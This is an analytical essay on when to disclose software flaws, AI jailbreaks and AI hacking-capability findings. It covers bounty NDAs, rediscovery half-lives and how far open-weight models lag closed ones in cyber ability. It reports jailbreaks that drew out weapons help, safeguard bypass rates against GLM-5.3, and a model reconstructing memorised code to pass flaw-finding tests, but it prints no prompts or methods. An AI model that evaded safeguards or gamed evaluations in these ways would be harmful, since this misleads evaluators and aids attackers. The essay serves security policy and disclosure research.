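Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers not to assume that disclosure helps defenders in AI as it does in software. In their framework, a publication helps attackers less if they would have found the same thing anyway or lack the skill to use it. It helps defenders less if no good defence exists, or if the defence is expensive or slow to spread. By these criteria, disclosing software flaws tends to favour defenders, because attackers often find the flaws themselves and patches often take only weeks, remove the flaw completely and spread automatically.

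Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is harder to fix than a software flaw because it often exploits ordinary social life instead of a line of code. In one of their examples, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. The vulnerability was people's trust in a familiar voice, which nobody can patch and few would want to remove. Software that detects synthetic speech or text might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, on security grounds alone, publication would do more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases.

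They were writing mainly about text generators and fake voices, at a time when few people used chatbots hosted by AI companies. In their framework, central control is an advantage for defenders, and one example is a change to a website's code. The same advantage applies to a hosted model, since a fix to it has no patch gap. The API flaws that Carlini's and Gu's teams reported were in hosted models.

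It is less certain whether a good fix exists. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart have tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards using non-public details. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the testers' findings led Anthropic to make narrow repairs and also to change the architecture of the filters that screen its models' inputs and outputs. So developers can do more than block a prompt, at least when they work closely with testers, but an outside finder who sends one email can expect a smaller change.

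Shevlane and Dafoe's argument therefore looks too pessimistic for many flaws in hosted models. It looks stronger when the fix has to be made outside the developer's control, such as in downloaded weights, other companies' models or society at large. The evaluator's capability finding mostly belongs to this second group.

The argument that publishing is riskier in AI than in software doesn't count against private warnings, which help defenders and give attackers nothing, provided they don't leak. If the argument is right, researchers have more reason to notify the developer first.

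### The terms developers set

Anthropic's bug bounty terms of May 2026 cover flaws in its software and infrastructure. Anyone who finds a flaw may not reveal even that it exists until Anthropic gives written permission. The company promises to acknowledge reports within three business days but sets no deadline for deciding whether to give permission. It says it supports researchers' right to publish, wants only to coordinate the timing, and will never try to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies.

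These terms exclude jailbreaks, which finders should send to a separate email address that differs from the one in Anthropic's 2025 policy.

OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that researchers must gain admission, sign an NDA and accept the company's grading against undisclosed criteria. Anthropic forbids participants from discussing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its consent. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications.

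Anthropic has a much more open channel for jailbreaks that get its model Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can use it without signing an NDA, but Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened it because of outside pressure, after an alleged jailbreak of this kind led the US government to shut down access to the model.

The finder's freedom to publish depends heavily on which side the company is on:

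| Situation | When the finder may publish |
|---|---|
| Anthropic reports a flaw in another company's software, from January 2027 | After 30 days for high and critical severity or 45 for others, even without a fix |
| An outsider reports a software flaw to Anthropic | After Anthropic confirms in writing |
| An outsider reports a cyber jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 | After coordinating the timing with Anthropic |
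| An outsider takes part in Anthropic's weapons bounty | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI reports a flaw in another company's software | Usually with the vendor's consent, but OpenAI may go ahead without it |
| An outsider takes part in OpenAI's weapons bounty | Only with OpenAI's consent |

If faster discovery by AI is a reason for software vendors to accept a 30-day limit, it is hard to see why Anthropic, which can update its own servers, should have no limit. OpenAI is a little more consistent, since it prefers disclosure by consent both when it reports flaws and when it receives reports, but it reserves the option to disclose without consent, which its bounty participants don't have.

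The companies have a reasonable argument for some lasting secrecy about jailbreaks that draw out help with weapons. A prompt may still work on another company's model after the first has blocked it, and the output can be dangerous even if the prompt no longer works. This is a reason to keep prompts and outputs secret, but the NDAs also cover the jailbreak's existence and how long the company took to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower NDAs, under which researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected developers. Both look for jailbreaks themselves and have an interest in easier terms, but their proposal seems right on its merits.

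An NDA may also keep an evaluator from warning other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether a participant may report a jailbreak to a second developer whose model it also affects. Evaluators should settle this before signing, because they may otherwise have to choose between breaking a contract and leaving another company's users exposed.

### Legal risk and unanswered reports

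Researchers who avoid the bounty programmes have less legal protection. Developers' usage policies forbid people to seek harmful outputs, which is what jailbreak researchers do. Many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, but it may not cover jailbreak research. Anthropic's 2025 promise applies to research that follows its disclosure policy, which excludes adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic alone decides who has acted in good faith, and its promise can't bind prosecutors or other companies.

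Anthropic's safe harbour also requires reports to be "unconditional" and free of threats, which could worry a finder who wants to set a disclosure deadline. Stating a date should be safe, since Anthropic asks finders to include any plans for publication. A finder would be wise to present the date as a plan and not link it to payment.

Some reports get no answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, using the address the company gives for such problems. He included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a highly destructive chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave also tried the feedback tools built into Google's product. They found that they could report a single bad answer but could not describe a jailbreak method, and they got no assurance that anyone would act.

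They suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of this, because a written record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence. The incentive is real, but they have no direct evidence that it explains any particular silence, and an overworked safety team would produce the same result.

A rejected report can be worth sending again with better evidence. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), a researcher named Green reported in May 2026 a flaw in how several companies handle their models' hidden reasoning. By Green's account, the companies did not acknowledge any security implications. A second team then scanned public datasets and recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords. They sent full details to the model providers, to Microsoft, and to Hugging Face, which hosts datasets. The providers acknowledged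 the report, and afterwards the team could no longer make the attack work. The evidence of real harm may have persuaded the providers to act, though they could have been working on a fix since May.

If a developer doesn't reply, the finder can try another contact there and then bring in CERT/CC or a government body such as AISI. When the publication date arrives, she can report that the jailbreak exists, what kind of harm it allows and that the developer did not reply, while withholding the prompts. This puts pressure on the company and gives attackers much less information than a full description would.

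### Proposals for shared reporting

In *From bugs to bypasses* (September 2025), AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considered how far software disclosure practice could apply to AI safeguard bypasses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they broadly welcomed public reporting programmes but warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work. They advised developers to define a programme's scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before opening it, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, notes that the agencies also wanted developers to have mature security processes first, because developers without them might mishandle reports. The agencies left open how to judge severity, how public a programme should be and what to do about attacks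 that work on several companies' models.

FLARE-AI deals mainly with that last problem. It is a free, open-source form that turns one report into a standard machine-readable file and sends it to the developers, coordinators and databases the finder selects. Only six fields are compulsory, and the finder can also download the report and send it manually. The form accepts almost any kind of flaw, whether or not someone could exploit it deliberately. Longpre and colleagues take this broad scope from a 2025 paper on AI flaw reporting that Longpre also led.

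Their survey of 12 existing systems shows the need for FLARE-AI. Only three let finders stay anonymous, and eight coordinate with other organisations. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed. FLARE-AI should make notifying five companies much less tedious, but it can't make any of them reply. It is also too new for anyone to know whether it leads to faster fixes.

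Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to go further and set up an independent clearinghouse. It would grade jailbreak reports by a common standard and alert every affected developer under a limited embargo. It would then help the finder publish and pay them a bounty from a fund that developers pay into. This would take the grading away from companies that have a reason to play down their own flaws. However, the clearinghouse's files would be an obvious target for thieves. Developers would also have to give up some control voluntarily, and judging by their current NDAs, they seem reluctant to do so.

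The clearinghouse would also publish how long each developer takes to fix reported jailbreaks. Outsiders can't see those figures now, so a finder who sets a deadline of 30, 60 or 90 days is largely guessing how much time the developer needs.

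## How long a secret flaw stays secret

A finder who delays publication is betting that attackers won't learn of the flaw in the meantime. Even if everyone she has told keeps quiet, someone else may find the same flaw independently (rediscovery), or an attacker may work it out from the fix (reconstruction). In reconstruction, the attacker compares the program before and after the patch to see what changed. This is possible only once the vendor releases the patch, but many users will not have installed it by then.

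When a developer blocks a jailbreak on its own servers, attackers get no patch to compare with the old version, so the main risk is that someone else rediscovers the jailbreak. However, nearly all the data is about ordinary software.

The half-life of secrecy is the time after which there is a 50% chance that an attacker has an unpublished finding. Nobody can measure it directly, because attackers don't announce what they have found. Researchers have instead counted how often a flaw known to one group turns up somewhere the researchers can see.

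### Two studies from 2017

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* is a study by Ablon and Andy Bogart for the research institute RAND. A private group of hackers, which they call BUSBY and treat as a stand-in for a government's hackers, gave them records of 207 exploits (working attacks) and the flaws behind them, from 2002 to 2016. For each year, Ablon and Bogart calculated the share of the group's secret flaws that other people had found and made public by the end of the year, then removed those flaws from the pool before moving to the next year. The median share was 5.7% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals.

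*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, from the bug records of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. It counted a flaw as rediscovered when two separate parties had reported it.

Herr and colleagues first put the rate at 15 to 20% a year, but lowered it to 12.7% in October 2017. The first version of their paper had relied on Chrome's own "duplicate" labels, and a manual check showed that many of those reports came from Google's automatic testing tool or from one person reporting twice.

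The two studies differ mainly because they sampled different flaws. Skilled people had chosen the flaws in BUSBY to build attacks on, and these were probably harder to find than the average flaw in a bug tracker. RAND also counted a flaw only once it became public, whereas Herr and colleagues counted it once the vendor received a second private report. The bug-tracker data is the closer match for a finder who is about to report a flaw.

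Neither study counts people who find a flaw and tell nobody. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about RAND's figure, which measures how often secret flaws become public, not how often an adversary also finds them and keeps quiet. Herr and colleagues also stop counting once a patch is out, because hardly anyone reports a flaw that the vendor has already fixed. The true rates are therefore likely to be higher.

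Herr and colleagues also quote figures from the bug bounty company Bugcrowd that bear on whether severity should affect a deadline. Hunters rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two tiers. Silvanovich's claim that severity has no effect on discovery therefore looks too strong, though the most severe flaws were rediscovered less often, and we would expect the opposite if people searched hardest for them. Attackers may behave differently from bounty hunters.

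### From yearly rates to half-lives

If others find a share *p* of the remaining secret flaws each year, the share still secret after *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*. This share falls to one half after ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *p*) years, the half-life. At RAND's annual rate of 5.7%, the half-life is −0.693 divided by −0.0587, or 11.8 years.

| Data | Found again in a year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's private stockpile | 5.7% | 11.8 years |
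| Herr and colleagues, first version | 15–20% | 3.1–4.3 years |
| Herr and colleagues, revised | 12.7% | 5.1 years |
| Chrome only | 10.8% | 6.1 years |
| Firefox only | 14.0% | 4.6 years |
| Android only | 21.9% | 2.8 years |
| OpenSSL only (2 flaws of 57) | 3.5% | 19.5 years |

These half-lives are misleading for short delays, because the formula assumes that the chance of rediscovery stays constant. More than 60% of the recorded rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original report. Chrome's six-year half-life implies that about 3% of flaws would get a second report within three months, but the actual figure was 9.5%. For Android, the formula gives 6%, but the actual figure was 20.2%. Easy flaws are probably rediscovered quickly, so the ones that remain are harder to find. Counting also stops once a flaw is patched, so later rediscoveries are missing from the data.

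RAND's 12-year figure is also hard to reconcile with the rest of its data, and is probably too long even for a government's stockpile. Ablon gives the flaws an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, which means a half-life of 4.8 years if they are lost at a constant rate. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half. Part of the gap may come from flaws that stopped working because the vendor happened to rewrite the code. The yearly figure is a median, so a few bad years barely affect it. It also includes flaws that the group acquired late in a year, which outsiders had little time to find independently.

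Peter Swire, a law professor who served on President Obama's surveillance review group, argued in 2015 that the half-life of secrets was falling. He was writing about intelligence agencies, whose secrets had become easier for insiders to copy and for outsiders to piece together online. He did not estimate a rate, and leaks by insiders are a different problem from other people rediscovering a flaw. But his advice to plan for secrets to come out sooner also applies to software flaws, because many more people now have good tools for finding them.

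### Has AI made rediscovery faster?

In late April 2026, the security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop avoid paying. The company replied that he was the eleventh person to report it since March. Ten repeat reports in about six weeks is roughly one every four days, which would give that flaw a half-life of around three days. This case is weak evidence about the typical flaw, though. Anand wrote about it because the number of reports was so striking, and an easily exploited hole in a public website would have attracted many bounty hunters even before they had AI.

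Maintainers of open-source software report something similar. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, wrote in April that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws before the embargoes ended. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once.

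Bagnall's figure of a third is the nearest thing to a field rate from 2026, but it is one developer's impression and has no stated time period. If it refers to reports that stay open for 90 days, the half-life is about five months; if they stay open for 30 days, it is about seven weeks. A third is not much higher than the 28% that Bugcrowd saw in one tier before 2018. It is far above OpenSSL's 3.5%, however, and OpenSSL is probably more like Samba than a typical bounty programme is.

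Anthropic says it is "seeing a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" as models improve, but it does not publish the rate. It could probably estimate it better than anyone else has, because it has reported thousands of flaws to maintainers, who often know whether someone else found the same flaw first.

Silvanovich reports that Project Zero went from finding a few flaws a year to finding several a week in the same products, which is roughly a fiftyfold rise. If attackers' searches had sped up by the same factor and still covered the same flaws, a half-life of 5.1 years would shrink to about five weeks, and the chance of rediscovery during a 90-day embargo would rise from 3% to more than 80%. This is close to a worst case, because Project Zero has excellent access to models and people who can check the results, and some of its new finds may be flaws that few others would come across.

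Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that secrecy has already lost most of its value because attackers can ask their own models for flaws. But he adds that attackers probably face the same bottleneck as defenders, which is working out which of a model's many findings are real. So a flaw that an attacker's model has found may stay unused for a while because the attacker hasn't checked it.

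### What laboratory tests add

Laboratory tests give conflicting figures for how often separate searches find the same flaw. In a test reported in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026), the security company Echo had three models search the same three open-source projects. After Echo removed repeats and false alarms, 121 possible flaws remained. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three. On average, a flaw found by one model had about a 16% chance of also being found by a given second model. However, an attacker can run several models, and the cheapest search cost about $22.

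Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, found much more overlap. They took 95 published flaws that their company, AISLE, had found with AI and tested whether ten cheap models could find them again. The best model found 65, and the ten together found 85. But the researchers told each model which files to examine, usually a few hundred to a few thousand lines of code, whereas an attacker would have to search the whole program. The type of software also made a large difference. When the models were given some background on the code, all ten found 21 of the flaws, 18 of them in web applications written in JavaScript or PHP. Of the 11 that no model found, nine were in C, the language used for much internet infrastructure.

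A smaller test suggests that repeating a leading model's discoveries can be difficult. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three other models on six flaws linked to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. The best model found the assigned flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, the second in one, and the third in none. Models newer than those tested last spring would probably do better.

*PROBE* (2026) helps explain why the results vary so much. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna searched for known bugs nine times. Another model had a 5% chance of finding a bug that Luna always missed, but an 87% chance of finding one that Luna found every time. The bugs found in different runs of the same model also overlapped with each other far more than with a list of bugs that humans had identified. So if a finder runs a model on the code repeatedly and it finds her flaw nearly every time, she should assume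 that others will find it soon. A flaw that she found by hand and that models keep missing may stay secret much longer.

None of these tests measures how many days pass before an attacker finds a flaw, and there seems to be no published 2026 study that does. Rediscovery has probably become faster, since people who handle reports for several unrelated organisations say so and the tools have clearly improved. But a single new half-life to replace the 2017 figures would be a guess.

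### How quickly attackers can work back from a patch

The best-known series over time comes from Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, an incident-response company that Google owns. It tracks the average time between a vendor's patch and the first known attack. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports 63 days for 2018. Mandiant's earlier reports put the average at 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and at 5 days for 2023. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which covers attacks in 2025, puts it at about minus seven days, meaning that the first known attack came, on average, about a week before the patch.

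Most of that fall came before AI models were much good at this work, so they can't be the main cause of it.

A negative average means that attacks often began before the patch existed. The series mixes attackers who discovered a flaw themselves with attackers who worked it out from the fix. Suppose one group exploits a flaw 20 days before its patch, and another works out a different flaw from its patch and exploits it 6 days after the patch's release. The average is minus seven days, even though the second group needed six days. The series is good evidence that users have less time than they used to, but it doesn't show how long attackers take to work out a flaw from its patch.

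More direct evidence is limited. Anand read the announcement of a fix for a popular web library and, using AI for most of the work, had an attack running against his own test program in 30 minutes. The attack could only make the program stop responding, and this was a single trial by a skilled person. Criminals seem to have similar tools. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a Google and Mandiant report on an attack system that exploited patched flaws with no human input.

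The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). That figure covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and most flaws are never exploited. CyberScoop reports that Garrity counted 1,061 flaws found with AI in the first half of 2026. Attackers were known to have exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which was about the same as the rate for all flaws.

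### Whether to wait after a patch

Project Zero no longer waits 30 days after a patch to publish the full details of a flaw, while Anthropic still does, presumably to give users time to install the fix. Silvanovich assumes that attacks begin as soon as a patch is released, which she calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". She thinks Project Zero's wait gave users a "false sense of secrecy".

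Delaying the written explanation of a patched flaw hurts defenders, who could use the details to check whether they are exposed, watch for attacks and decide how urgently to update. The delay has no benefit if every attacker can read a patch as easily as an explanation, but attackers differ in skill. Bagnall argues that patching everyone at the same time matters more now because AI helps low-skilled opportunists build attacks from a patch or an announcement. For the same reason, it may be worth withholding a clear explanation from them for a few weeks.

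The 1.3% figure also gives some support to waiting. Attackers could probably reconstruct many more flaws than they use, so they must be choosing among them, and a detailed public report could make a flaw they had ignored more attractive. But they may ignore most flaws because they have little use for them, in which case a report would change nothing.

Slow patching limits what a delay in publishing can achieve. In *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, Poireault (2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to be using, which owners have the most reason to fix quickly. A 30-day delay would end long before most of those flaws were patched. It would still help people who update within the month, who may be a large group for products that update themselves, such as browsers.

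The type of software should matter too, and the two policies seem to be the wrong way round. Most of Anthropic's reports go to open-source projects, where anyone can read the fix line by line, so delaying the explanation hides relatively little. Project Zero also reports flaws in closed-source products, where an attacker has to compare compiled programs to find the fix, so an explanation may save more work. AI has made that comparison easier, but closed-source fixes are probably still harder to read.

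Researchers could test Project Zero's assumption fairly cheaply. They could give one set of AI models only the patches for a sample of old flaws and another set both the patches and the full reports, then compare how often and how quickly each set produced a working attack in a sealed test environment. Both sets should include the cheap models that unskilled attackers are likely to use. If the reports made little difference, there would be no good reason to hold them back.

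Showing an effect on real attacks would be harder. Anthropic could randomly assign some reports to be published with the patch and others 30 days later, then count the attacks on each group. But if attackers use only 1.3% of flaws, they would use about eight of the 629 that maintainers had patched by early November. The company would need around 1,800 flaws in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate under immediate publication. It may have that many within a year or two.

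Project Zero's records will allow a rougher comparison from February 2027. Under its 60-day rule, the details of a flaw patched on day 10 will come out 50 days after the patch, and the details of one patched on day 50 will come out 10 days after. If flaws patched late are attacked no more often than those patched early, that would favour dropping the wait, although vendors choose which flaws to patch first, so the two groups will differ in other ways.

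## How fast the hazard of an AI capability finding ages

No patch removes a capability everywhere, so the hazard of a capability finding often falls only because attackers get the same ability anyway. For most attackers, that happens when someone releases an open-weight model with that ability.

Suppose a researcher learns that a closed model, which people can use only through its developer, can write working attacks on web browsers. The developer can watch for such requests, ban accounts and withdraw the model, so keeping quiet about the ability denies attackers something useful. Five months later, a company releases an open-weight model that is about as good. Attackers can now run it on their own machines, where nobody monitors it, and remove any refusals the company trained into it. They would learn little from the researcher's finding that they couldn't learn by trying the new model.

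The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model of similar ability. It sets a rough upper limit on how long secrecy about a capability can help. The lag starts at the closed model's release, so if a researcher notices the capability three months into a five-month lag, secrecy can help for at most about two more months.

Secrecy can lose its value well before an open model has the same capability, if attackers have another way to get the same result. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers could already find many of the bugs that Anthropic's Mythos was finding without using such a model. A finding that includes a method, on the other hand, may stay hazardous after an open model catches up. The finding that a model can write browser attacks is stale once an open model can write them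 too, but a technique that improves any model's results could still help someone who has the open one.

### Four to seven months behind

The most detailed public measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI tested two open-weight models from Chinese companies, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models that had done about as well. It put the lag at 4 to 7 months. In its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

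Part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, while the hardest eight normally take a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

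AISI also ran the models on simulated networks, where they had to carry out a whole attack unaided. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11, about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore more than seven months, so the headline range slightly understates it.

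AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Unskilled attackers would be stuck either way, so the network lag is probably the better guide to when they can launch whole attacks. The narrow-task lag is probably the better guide to when skilled attackers get useful help.

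Safeguards hardly got in the way. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but not persistently enough to impede the testing.

The study probably overstates the lag a little, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models. It also covers only hacking, on networks with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI warned, in a caveat that proved important within weeks, that its figures did not predict when open models would match Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models whose hacking ability had jumped in April.

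### Why the estimates disagree

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Its results for GLM-5.2 were much closer to AISI's. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability, which again puts it four months behind. In overall ability, including software engineering, science and mathematics, it was closer to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

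| Open-weight model | Evaluator and test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI | Not a single model | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
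| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4% and Opus 4.8 at 90.9%, which suggests no lag. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Models all score near the top on easy tests, and answers to public tests can leak into training data. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test.

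The evaluators also convert scores into months of lag differently. AISI looks for the closed model with the most similar results. CAISI uses item response theory, a method from exam marking that places models and tasks on one scale according to which models solve which tasks. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points above it should succeed ten times out of eleven. The lag is the time since a closed model was at the same point on the scale, and a model's position is uncertain when it is based on few tasks. For example, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) ranks Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, above GLM-5.2, but K3's estimate has a wider margin of error than the others because it rests on one benchmark.

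That benchmark, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores how powerful an attack it can build from each. Even on a single benchmark, results depend heavily on the set-up. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that when Japan's AI Safety Institute tried the benchmark on GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, it averaged 0.61 points out of 16, far below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The logs showed that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the marking tool on 32 of the 41 tasks.

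The institute changed three settings for how the test software handled the model's reasoning between turns. GLM-5.3 then scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37, against 5.22 for Opus 4.8. The institute made the changes together, so it does not know which mattered. Z.ai's own figure was about 8.70. CAISI got about 9.8, but it kept the best of three attempts at each task, whereas the Japanese institute allowed one.

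An evaluator who stopped after the first run would have concluded that Z.ai's models had got worse. Mistakes like this usually make open models look weaker than they are, and attackers can keep adjusting the settings for as long as they like, so a measured lag is somewhat more likely to be too long than too short.

However, old flaws and their fixes are public, so a model may have memorised the answers in training. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in which the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs the company examined. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memorisation may distort the gap between models less than it distorts their scores. Still, a good result on known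 flaws is weaker evidence of how a model will do on new ones.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The company's researchers were used to models that could find flaws. They were most worried that Mythos Preview could also turn flaws into working components and combine those into a complete attack (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*).

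In late July, open models still looked far from that. In the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 never reached the top level of ExploitBench, where an attacker can run any code, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. K3 did better at attacking networks. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, and completed the attack in one of ten runs.

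Three weeks later, on 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company held back the weights for two weeks because it thought the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that the weights came out after that delay, which puts the release at about 28 August, 143 days (4.7 months) after 7 April.

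Anthropic compared Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 in September. Mythos Preview produced a working browser exploit in 56 of 410 attempts (13.7%) and GLM-5.3 in 50 (12.2%). If the attempts were independent, a difference of six successes could easily be chance. Anthropic's paper, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), also reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

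Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that a free rival is dangerous, but two other evaluations support its conclusion. CAISI had published an assessment on 17 September that found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In the Japanese institute's tests, GLM-5.3 gained the ability to run any code on seven of the 41 tasks, while GLM-5.2 did so on none. These tests ran V8 without the protections that surround it in a real browser. Anthropic's work apparently went further, since the French news site Le Fil IA (2026) mentions a reliable attack on Chrome that a lighter version of the model assembled.

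GLM-5.3 was further behind on broader measures. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI, uses an index that combines results from several hacking tests. GLM-5.3's score matches that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier, which would be before Mythos Preview. Irregular gave the model 13 scenarios that each required a multistage attack, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, but the company had already seen the start of the same progression in GPT-5.2, which came out about eight months before GLM-5.3.

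The difference probably arose because Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, by letting it practise in controlled environments. The 4.7-month lag therefore applies to one skill that a competitor chose to work on. Open-weight models might take much longer to match a skill that none of their developers care about. Publishing a finding might also shorten the lag, if developers learn from it which skill is worth training.

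GLM-5.3 also shows how suddenly a gap can close. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes all the gains to further training. GLM-5.2 had been available to download since 16 June. About ten weeks of extra training was therefore enough to add the ability to write full exploits to a model that anyone could already download. Another group with enough computing power and expertise might have done the same without announcing it, and comparing release dates would not have revealed it.

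A Lawfare commentary concludes that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should focus on improving security. The GLM-5.3 case supports the view that restrictions on a few closed models can't last. They can still be useful, because 143 days is long enough to fix a good deal of software if people start on the first day.

### Falling prices

An ability also spreads when it gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate the cost halves every 3.2 months, and it would fall by nearly two-thirds over the 143 days between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Some prices have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18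 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

Those figures cover benchmarks in general, and the cost of hacking may fall at a different rate. AISI's study compares hacking costs directly. On the narrow tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the same comparison between Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro, the costs were $12.50 and $0.28, a 45-fold difference. A full run at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro also got less far.

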